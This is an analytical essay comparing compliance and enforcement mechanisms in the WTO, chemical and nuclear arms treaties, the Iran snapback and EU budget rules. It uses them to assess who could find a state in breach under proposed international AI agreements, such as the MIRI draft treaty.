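WTO members have been trying to restore a working dispute settlement system for more than four years and are still at an early stage. In June 2022 ministers set a deadline of 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, began coordinating talks in February 2023, but they ended a year later when his government reportedly dismissed him. Usha Dwarka-Canabady took over in May 2024, and members missed the deadline that December. As of September 2026, *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), a Trade β Blog chronology by two long-time observers of the organisation, reported convergence only on making the system easier for developing countries to use.

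The DSB's chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, restarted discussions in June 2026 (Kanth 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). In September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history and what earlier talks had covered (Trade β Blog 2026, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*). In October the United States objected even to the chair summarising members' views. Ministers are next due to meet in 2028.

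If panel reports were final, reverse consensus would work again even with the Appellate Body empty. This would also remove the appellate judges the United States objects to. But nobody could correct a panel's legal mistakes, and panels might start to contradict each other, although so far they have mostly followed the Appellate Body's old rulings.

Members can amend the Dispute Settlement Understanding only by consensus, so a state that benefits from the lack of a working Appellate Body can block the reform that would fix it. Two governments can already agree not to appeal in a particular dispute, and members could probably expand that practice more easily than change the rule for everyone.

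Final reports would not help much if the accused state could keep a panel from judging its conduct. The GATT has an exception for measures that protect a country's essential security, and the United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether it applies. The Biden administration openly rejected panel rulings against the United States on this point. Naidu writes that the United States is now pressing for the exception to be fully "self-judging", and warns that this could shield much industrial policy from challenge. A similar clause would seriously weaken an AI treaty, because a government could describe almost any advanced training run as a matter of national security.

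### What losing states do after adoption

A losing state can also keep a measure in place after the DSB has adopted the report. It is hard to say how often this happens. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts as resolved 46% of complaints against the United States from 1995 to September 2025, 47% of those against China, 52% of those against the EU and 36% of those against Russia, which had faced only 11 complaints.

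These figures are not compliance rates, because Comerma's "resolved" disputes include settlements and withdrawn complaints, and some of the others were still in progress or had never reached a ruling. They therefore cannot be compared with the 90% rate of full or partial success under the GATT.

Comerma's totals suggest the largest powers have more trouble settling with each other. The four had resolved about 42% of the complaints they brought against one another, compared with 52% of those from all other members. Rivalry may explain some of the gap, but so could differences in the subjects or ages of the disputes.

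Some losing states delay for decades. The DSB's agenda for October 2026 included progress reports on eight rulings that members had not fully carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026). In 2000 the United States lost a case over a law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. By June 2026 it had updated its first progress report in that case 246 times. In April it said only that it would keep consulting the EU and Congress.

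Eight cases is a small number compared with the more than 250 panel reports issued in WTO disputes by 2019. Most losing states probably did enough to satisfy their opponents, or their opponents stopped pressing. But *Busier than ever* found that follow-up disputes over compliance had become a markedly larger share of the caseload by 2018, so clearly many governments disagreed about whether the loser had done enough.

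WTO remedies also do not cover past harm. A state that removes an illegal duty after four years does not have to repay the exporters it harmed in the meantime, so delay is often worthwhile even for a government that intends to comply eventually.

A more encouraging example is the EU's response after Indonesia and Malaysia won rulings against its restrictions on biofuels made from palm oil. The EU reviewed the data behind its rules in January 2026, and in April it told the DSB that it had amended the rules to comply (EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (2026)). Indonesia's request for permission to retaliate may have hurried the EU, though the review began before the DSB took up that request in March. On 15 June, Indonesia and the EU agreed to suspend the arbitration over retaliation so that the EU's compliance could be examined first, while preserving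 Indonesia's right to retaliate later (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026)). Both complainants still disputed that the EU had complied.

Retaliation has often failed even when large economies used it. Howse recalls that the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and its banana import rules for years while the winning states retaliated. Raising tariffs also hurts the retaliating country's own consumers and importers, and the losing state may find the tariffs easier to bear than a fight with the domestic industry that the disputed measure protects.

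A small state has even less leverage. Antigua and Barbuda, with a population of about 100,000, won a case against US restrictions on internet gambling. Higher tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States, so the WTO allowed it to suspend protection for American intellectual property instead. Although Antigua had won at every step that reverse consensus governs, Howse writes that it never found a way to use this right because of the imbalance of power between the two countries.

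## Have arms control and EU rules reversed the default in the same way?

Arms control negotiators, the UN Security Council and the EU have all reversed a default, but at different steps from the WTO. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. Under the snapback rule, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. EU fines for excessive budget deficits stand unless a large majority of finance ministers rejects them. At the WTO, reverse consensus makes a panel's finding binding almost automatically. The other rules lead to an inspection or a penalty, and they work only if somebody is willing to start the process.

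### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997. Its members run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. An Executive Council of 41 states oversees compliance, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory.

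1. The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and only by a vote of three quarters of all its members.
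4. If the Council does not stop them, the inspectors gather the facts and report on how far the accused state cooperated. Every member receives the report.
5. The Council reviews the report. It considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, which is three quarters of the Council's 41 members, rounded up. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them support it, abstain or stay away. If neither sits on the Council, 11 members must do so for the inspection to go ahead.

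A complainant at the WTO can secure adoption of a report on its own, but a state that requests a challenge inspection needs some other members not to vote against it. In the imagined AI treaty's ten-state council, the three-quarters majority needed to block an inspection would be eight votes. If both disputing states were excluded, all eight remaining members would have to vote against the inspection, so the complainant would need only one of them not to.

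The rule gets inspectors into the country but does not guarantee them full access to the site. The accused state must give them enough access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the convention. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. They can watch the exits in the meantime, which helps if the evidence is a chemical reactor. However, a data centre's operator could delete the records of a training run without moving anything off the site.

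The finding itself needs an ordinary vote. Trapp (2019), a former OPCW official, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, which is 28 votes. Fourteen members can therefore prevent a finding by withholding their support. Trapp adds that the convention is vague about who determines noncompliance. Some negotiators expected the Council to do it, while others insisted that each state should judge for itself.

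### Why nobody has asked for one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although members have had serious grounds for one. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and American threats of military strikes. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks, and other governments doubted that Syria had declared its whole programme.

The Council had already given members an even easier way to obtain an inspection. In September 2013 it instructed the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection by any majority, but no member ever used this right either, which is good evidence that something other than the voting rule held governments back.

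Trapp suggests that members feared the political risks, and that a botched inspection could also have damaged the procedure. There are other plausible reasons. A government has to reveal some of what it knows to request an inspection, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present their report as proof of innocence. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return. For years, the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention without asking for a challenge inspection of either.

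After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain pursued the case as a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison. According to Trapp, British statements alluded to an undeclared Russian programme, but Britain never formally raised it as a question of noncompliance.

In Syria, the Director-General set up two missions with the government's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and the other to check Syria's declaration. They did useful work, but only within the limits that Syria, and later Russia, would support. Members had never negotiated the missions' terms of reference, which made it easier for opponents to accuse them of bias. In 2025, after President Bashar al-Assad's fall, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 relevant sites besides those his government had declared, though inspectors could hardly have visited them all during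 a war.

An unused right might still deter cheating, because a state cannot be sure that nobody will invoke it. The Syrian case counts against relying on this, though Assad was fighting for survival and may have been unusually hard to deter.

OPCW members have also been reluctant to use their ordinary voting power. For about 15 years the Council acted essentially by consensus, and Trapp quotes one observer who called this a "culture of deferral". When it became clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, members spent more than a year negotiating a response. Their decision set reporting and monitoring requirements but used the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. This was arguably a sensible way to treat two states that were cooperating, and both eventually finished destroying their stockpiles.

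The OPCW later acted against Syria by voting. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks there. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The Council condemned Syria that July by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions; it needed 28. In April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15. Russia had used its veto in the Security Council to end an earlier investigation, but it had no veto at the OPCW. Voting therefore led to a finding and a penalty against a state with a powerful ally, while the reversed default has never led to an inspection.

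### Thirty votes for a nuclear test inspection

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty puts the burden on the states that want an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by abstaining. The requesting state and the state to be inspected may speak but not vote. If both sit on the Council, 20 abstentions are enough.

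The two rules differ most when many governments would rather not take sides. Suppose that, on a council of 51, 15 members want an inspection, 15 oppose it and 21 abstain. Under the test ban rule, the request would need 30 votes, so it would fail. Under a three-quarters rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, opponents would need 39 votes to block it, so the inspection would go ahead.

The 30-vote threshold was a late compromise. The chair's draft had required a simple majority, or 26 votes, and China had wanted two thirds, or 34. Requiring more than a simple majority may be less of a problem in a test ban because seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from abroad. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network or from states' own technical monitoring, so the Council would usually have some evidence before it voted.

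Once inspectors are at work, the default reverses. They send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling and any extension beyond 60 days each need a new majority vote. The treaty text published by the CTBTO, the test ban organisation, also lets the Council suspend an abusive requester's right to ask for inspections and to serve on the Council. This is a heavier penalty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where Article IX mentions only the cost of the inspection.

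Nobody has tested these rules in a real case. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

### How snapback turned the veto around

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and lifted the sanctions in earlier UN resolutions. This created the risk that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran later broke the deal.

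The drafters solved it by making the Council vote on the opposite question. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, quote the procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
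3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members. One permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue relief, and any seven members could do so by withholding their votes. Some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". A Russian or Chinese veto could not protect Iran, because the sanctions would return unless that resolution passed.

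A participant's belief that Iran was in significant breach was enough for a complaint, without an independent finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected Iranian sites, but snapback did not depend on its conclusions. Under the deal, an advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion on a dispute. The Council said it intended to take any such opinion into account, but the sanctions would return with or without one.

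Russia and China probably accepted this because the rule applied to one country and would expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. Both were also participants in the deal, so they had the same right to complain.

The United States was the first to try to use the rule, and its attempt showed that the procedure was automatic only if governments agreed on who could start it. It had left the JCPOA in May 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach. In a document circulated by the UN (2020), the United States argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not cancel its right to start snapback. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members disagreed. The Council's president took no action, and when the United States declared that the sanctions were back, almost no other government applied them.

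### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still in the deal, so their standing was much stronger. In a letter of 12 August 2025, which a UN report (2025) summarises, they asserted that the conditions for snapback had been met. They pointed out that they had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. They notified the Council on 28 August, seven weeks before the rule was due to expire.

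| Date | What the Security Council voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keeping the sanctions lifted | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 26 September 2025 | Delaying snapback until 18 April 2026 | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 17 September 2026 | Extending the expert panel on the sanctions | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions; Russia and China vetoed it |

Russia and China proposed the six-month delay. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), their draft urged the participants to resume negotiations immediately and welcomed a recent agreement between Iran and the IAEA. Both 2025 drafts received only four of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto.

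The outcome still depended on asking the Council whether to continue sanctions relief rather than whether to restore the sanctions. In a vote on restoring them, the nine governments that opposed continued relief could have supplied the nine votes required, but Russia or China would have vetoed the resolution. Instead, the sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so a UN briefing gives that date, while the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives 28 September.

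Russia, China and Iran argued that the process was invalid because the three European states had neither exhausted the deal's dispute procedure nor met their own obligations under it. Iran also said that it had reduced its compliance lawfully, in response to the American withdrawal in 2018.

The text of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. Under it, a participant has to submit a notification but does not have to have met its own commitments. The argument about the dispute procedure is harder to dismiss, because the participants had extended its time limit indefinitely in 2020 and disagreed over whether it had ever finished. But the resolution does not list completing that procedure as a condition either.

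The main facts were much less disputed. The deal had limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%, and by June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The parties mostly disagreed over whether Iran had a legal excuse, and an independent panel could have answered that kind of question. A panel would probably not have changed Russia's position, but Russia would have found a reasoned ruling harder to reject than its opponents' opinion.

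### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles. The EU and the United Kingdom reimposed them within days. Russia and China maintain that all UN measures ended under the nuclear deal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Their position matters because governments have to enforce UN sanctions themselves, and both were among Iran's most important partners.

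Snapback also revived a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations. The drafters had reversed the default for the sanctions but not for their enforcement. Sanctions committees have long decided by consensus, so a single member can stop them from acting. The UN Secretary-General proposed experts for the panel, but members never approved them.

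On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for noncompliance. Kossaify (2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*) described it as the first referral in 20 years. The next day, Russia and China opposed an attempt to reactivate the UN's Iran sanctions committee, according to Massoud (2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

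A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. The panel had not started work, and its mandate was due to run out on 26 September. Russia's delegation said that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, leaving no legal basis even for holding the meeting, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, answered that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

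Locetta had some grounds for suspicion, because a Russian veto in March 2024 had also ended the UN's expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. A group of governments then set up their own monitoring team. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported that by 1 October 2026 the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor sanctions on Iran. Such a body could gather evidence without Russian or Chinese approval, but Iran could more easily dismiss its reports as the work of its accusers.

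A few sanctions committees have avoided this kind of deadlock. Sievers and Daws mention that these committees have sometimes used reverse consensus, under the name "negative consensus", though the practice is not widespread. If the Iran committee had used it to appoint experts, Russia and China could not have kept the panel empty. But they could presumably have stopped the committee from adopting the practice.

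### Fines in the EU's budget rules

The EU gives a permanent institution, the European Commission, the power to start the process. EU budget rules require governments to keep their deficits to 3% of GDP. Finance ministers originally had to vote for each new step against a government that broke this limit. In November 2003 the Commission proposed tougher measures against France and Germany, but too few ministers voted for them. The two states could vote on each other's cases, though not on their own. The EU's Article 7 has the same weakness.

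In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the EU reversed the vote on fines for countries that use the euro. A fine still requires ministers to decide first that a government has not taken effective action to reduce its deficit. The Commission then has 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of the country's GDP, which takes effect unless ministers reject it by a qualified majority within 10 days. Only ministers from euro countries vote, and the accused state does not. In 2016, rejecting a fine would have taken at least 10 of the other 18 euro countries, representing at least 65% of the 18 countries' population.

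The EU rules were tested in 2016. Spain had run a deficit of about 5% of GDP the previous year, and Portugal about 4.4%. On 12 July ministers decided that neither country had taken effective action. The standard fine would have been roughly €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, and opponents would have struggled to find a majority to block it.

The rules let the Commission recommend reducing or cancelling a fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government concerned. Spain and Portugal sent requests, and on 27 July the Commission recommended that they pay nothing. The ministers accepted this in early August. Under the reversed vote, ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the recommendation, just as opponents of a fine would have needed one to block it.

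Governments could no longer easily rescue one another in the final vote, so they had more reason to lobby the Commission before it made a recommendation. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and usually a strict defender of the budget rules, reportedly urged commissioners not to fine Spain. The Commission was hardly neutral itself. Earlier that year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had explained its leniency towards France's budget by saying "because it is France".

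The decision was defensible as economic policy. Both countries were recovering from deep recessions, and a fine would have made their deficits slightly larger. Portugal's deficit fell below 3% in 2016 and Spain's in 2018. The threat of a fine may have contributed, but so did economic growth, and the two effects are hard to separate. However, the near-automatic penalty failed its test in this case because it depended on the Commission's judgement. No country has paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

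Two governments have paid fines for misreporting their public finances. Spain paid about €19 million after a 2015 decision over figures from the Valencia region, and Austria paid about €27 million after a 2018 decision over figures from Salzburg. Ministers imposed both fines by an ordinary vote in favour. These fines were much easier to accept because they were small and regional authorities had caused the misreporting.

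### What each rule makes automatic

| Rule | Who starts the process | Who establishes the facts | Votes needed to stop it | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO reverse consensus | The complainant | An independent panel | Every member present | The panel's finding |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member | OPCW inspectors, once they get access | 31 of 41 within 12 hours | An inspection |
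| Iran snapback | Any participant in the deal | Nobody had to | 9 of 15 within 30 days, with no permanent member against | UN sanctions |
| EU deficit fine | The Commission, after ministers decide that the government has not acted | The EU's statistical office and the Commission | A qualified majority of the other euro countries within 10 days | The fine |

The number of votes needed to stop a measure is a poor predictor of how often it takes effect. The WTO has the highest threshold, and its members have adopted hundreds of reports. The thresholds for challenge inspections and EU fines are also high, but those rules have produced no inspections or fines. Snapback had the lowest threshold, at nine votes, and it restored the sanctions. The willingness of a government or institution to start the process seems to matter more.

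Governments bring trade complaints routinely, but requesting a challenge inspection amounts to accusing another state of hiding weapons of mass destruction. The three European governments did not confront Iran until 2025, more than five years after opening the dispute procedure, when their right to act was about to expire. An expiry date may therefore help force a decision, though it can also make governments act before they have exhausted diplomacy.

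Snapback is also the only one of these rules that imposed a penalty without requiring anyone to establish the facts. It was fast, but the accused state's allies could still argue that there had never been a valid case. Under a similar rule in the imagined AI treaty, a government could trigger penalties against a rival by asserting that a training run had exceeded the cap. A majority could stop the penalties, but that would be little protection if the accuser had a few reliable allies.

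The OPCW can carry out routine inspections without one government having to accuse another. Its inspectors have made thousands of these visits to declared weapons sites and chemical plants since 1997. The visits cover only what members have declared, so they are a poor way to find a secret factory. But they have given the organisation a regular supply of facts, which its procedure for suspected cheating has never done.

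## Who would decide that a state had broken an AI agreement under current proposals?

No international agreement on AI in force in December 2026 appears to give any body the power to find that a state has broken it, except within the EU's legal system. The most detailed proposal for such an agreement would leave that decision to the United States and China acting together, so either could block a finding against itself. It would also let any member act against a suspected violator without a finding, using force as a last resort.

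### The instruments that exist

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The convention, which states outside Europe can also join, requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Members would meet in a Conference of the Parties, but Article 23 gives it no power to decide that a member is in breach. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help members settle disputes amicably. Each government must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Members could try to add a complaints procedure when they write the Conference's rules, but they must adopt those rules by consensus, so a single government that expected complaints could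 block the procedure.

The Conference's only penalty is to restrict a member's part in its work, and it can do this only if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for seriously violating the Council's founding principles. A different body decides on the expulsion, and the violation need not involve AI.

The convention would also not cover most of the conduct that an agreement on advanced AI would regulate. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would probably include the disputed training run in the imagined AI treaty. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) attributes the convention's weakness to the negotiations. American officials wanted general principles that covered only governments' own use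 of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI. European officials accepted a looser text to attract more countries, knowing that the EU's own AI Act would bind EU members anyway.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and would take effect at least three months after that. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The signatories included the United States but not China.

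The EU already has a way to make findings about AI that the accused government cannot veto. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the AI Act, and the judges decide without any government voting. But the Act mostly regulates companies, excludes military and national security uses, and sets no limit on the size of a training run.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might conclude that a company had broken a commitment, but no foreign government has made any commitment under the accord, so there is no state to accuse.

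The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could eventually produce evidence against a state, but somebody would still have to decide whether that state had broken the agreement. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia.

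### A council with two members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty with commentary. MIRI is an American non-profit which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic.

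Their draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computing. A state racing to build a leading model would probably break the limit by a wide margin, so disputes would be more about whether a run had happened than about whether it counted as a breach.

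Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to track chips and monitor their use. All "proactive" Council decisions require consensus. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

Under Article XI, any member state can raise a concern about a suspected violation by another state, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Council. If the Council "determines there was a violation", it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members use force.

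The draft does not define "proactive", and Article XI has no voting rule of its own. A government could argue that the consensus rule covers only changes of policy and that the Council may find a violation in some other way, but with two members and no tie-breaker, it would be hard to say how. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the Council performs its functions by "unanimous consensus". Nothing in Article III or Article XI excludes an accused member from the decision, so the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves.

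The same summary suggests that the Council could serve as a neutral arbitrator. It might be neutral in a dispute between two smaller states that neither power cares about, but it cannot be when one arbitrator is the accused and the other is the accused's main rival.

No other member would have a vote. A finding against Britain, for example, would need American and Chinese agreement, so Britain would be safe as long as the United States was willing to protect it. A state without a patron on the Council would have no such protection. The draft allows the Council to grow, but under the consensus rule each new Council member would add another veto.

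Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who matters in AI, that no agreement would work without both powers, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. These are good reasons to give the two powers a large say, but weaker reasons to let each judge its own case. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can find against any of them by a two-thirds vote. But the United States and China may value their lead in AI much more than they valued chemical weapons.

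### Who lets the inspectors in

Under Article X, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the inspection needs the Council's consensus. An accused Council member can therefore block the search for evidence as well as the finding. The commentary names the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections, but the draft reverses that convention's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. An AI inspection would not start until both powers had agreed to it, and Article X gives them no deadline.

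Once the Council approved an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The host and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent arguments over names, though a host could still obstruct inspections by refusing to put anyone on its list. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

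The draft is much stronger on sites that governments have declared. Members must put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities and accept continuous checks there. A training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved it in writing. The veto therefore works against the developer, since an American inspector can stop China from training a model of this size by refusing to sign.

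A run that started without those signatures would be an obvious breach. Under Article II, the accuser would also not have to prove a motive, because any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. These rules would settle many questions of fact before anyone made a complaint, much as routine visits do for chemical plants.

The technical body's power to act on what it learns is less secure. If it concludes that it cannot verify what a data centre's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. But a Council member can presumably veto that conclusion, so China could block it for a Chinese data centre and the United States for an American one.

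The technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments, and each government runs its own verification effort. Scher and colleagues took this approach partly from the American–Soviet missile treaties, in which each side judged the other's compliance for itself. In practice, the two governments would reach their own conclusions long before the Council discussed a finding, and might never need a finding at all.

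### Acting without a finding

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is building or about to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target can be another member, a state outside the agreement or a private group. The actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware.

Under the article, an action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The acting state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate if it meets these conditions.

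A state can act without any finding, deciding for itself whether the evidence is credible. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond as it would to any other violation. But the review presumably needs consensus too, so if the United States bombed a data centre in another country, it could veto the conclusion that the bombing was unjustified. For the two Council members, this is close to reverse consensus on the use of force, because an action stands unless every member, including the state that took it, agrees that it was wrong. A smaller state that acted alone would have no veto, and the United States and China could jointly rule against it.

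The Iranian snapback rule also let one state act on its own belief that Iran had broken the nuclear deal, but only to restore sanctions the Security Council had already approved.

Scher and colleagues answer that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its survival. They argue that written limits make abuse less likely, and that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence. They also hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will lead states to wait for a ruling before they act.

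Those deadlines apply only to the accused state's reply. Article XI sets none for the Council's decision. A government that knows its rival can veto the ruling has little reason to wait for it, so the veto makes unilateral action more likely. The bargain behind the WTO's dispute system was meant to end both the veto and unilateral judgements, but the MIRI draft keeps the veto for two states and lets every state act alone.

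Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept an attack by the other on its data centres as legitimate, whatever it had signed. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the Charter permits a strike before any attack, and training an AI system would be a new and difficult case. States outside the agreement would not have consented to Article XII.

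### Leaving before a finding

A member can withdraw under Article XV if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. After it leaves, other members can still take Protective Actions against it.

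In theory, this means a state would lose much more by leaving than Russia did by quitting the Council of Europe. But a state that wanted to leave to build advanced AI would be the least likely to give up its chips first, and the other members would again have to persuade or attack it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. One option they mention is for the United States and China to install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.

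Article XV does not suspend a departing state's rights during the notice period. If the United States or China gave notice, it would apparently keep its seat and its veto for another year, including its veto over the arrangements for removing its own chips.

### Fifteen members and a majority vote

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, took the opposite approach to voting. It appeared online as a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft's Executive Council has 15 members, each with one vote. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and all the treaty's members elect the other ten for two-year terms.

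Appointing or dismissing the agency's head requires a two-thirds vote, as does allowing exceptions to the training limits. Challenge inspections and "all other decisions" need only a majority. Findings must fall under "all other decisions" because no other rule covers them. The United States and China would each have one of 15 votes and no veto. An accused member could vote in its own case, but if all 15 members voted, it would need seven others on its side to defeat a finding.

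Members could block a decision more easily by staying away. The Council needs two thirds of its members, or ten, to meet, so six absences would stop it from deciding anything. China and Russia would need four of the ten elected members to join them. Absences could also help an accuser, because "majority" is not defined for findings. If it means a majority of those present, and only ten members attend, six votes would be enough to find a state in breach.

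As in the later draft, the inspected state must still approve the inspectors, so it keeps some power to delay. But this draft gives the agency a role that the later one does not give the technical body. The agency must keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it determines that a run violates the treaty, in which case it sends every member enough information to judge for itself. The draft does not specify which part of the agency makes this determination. If the technical staff make it, they could tell all members about a breach without waiting for the Council, but only if a government had declared the run.

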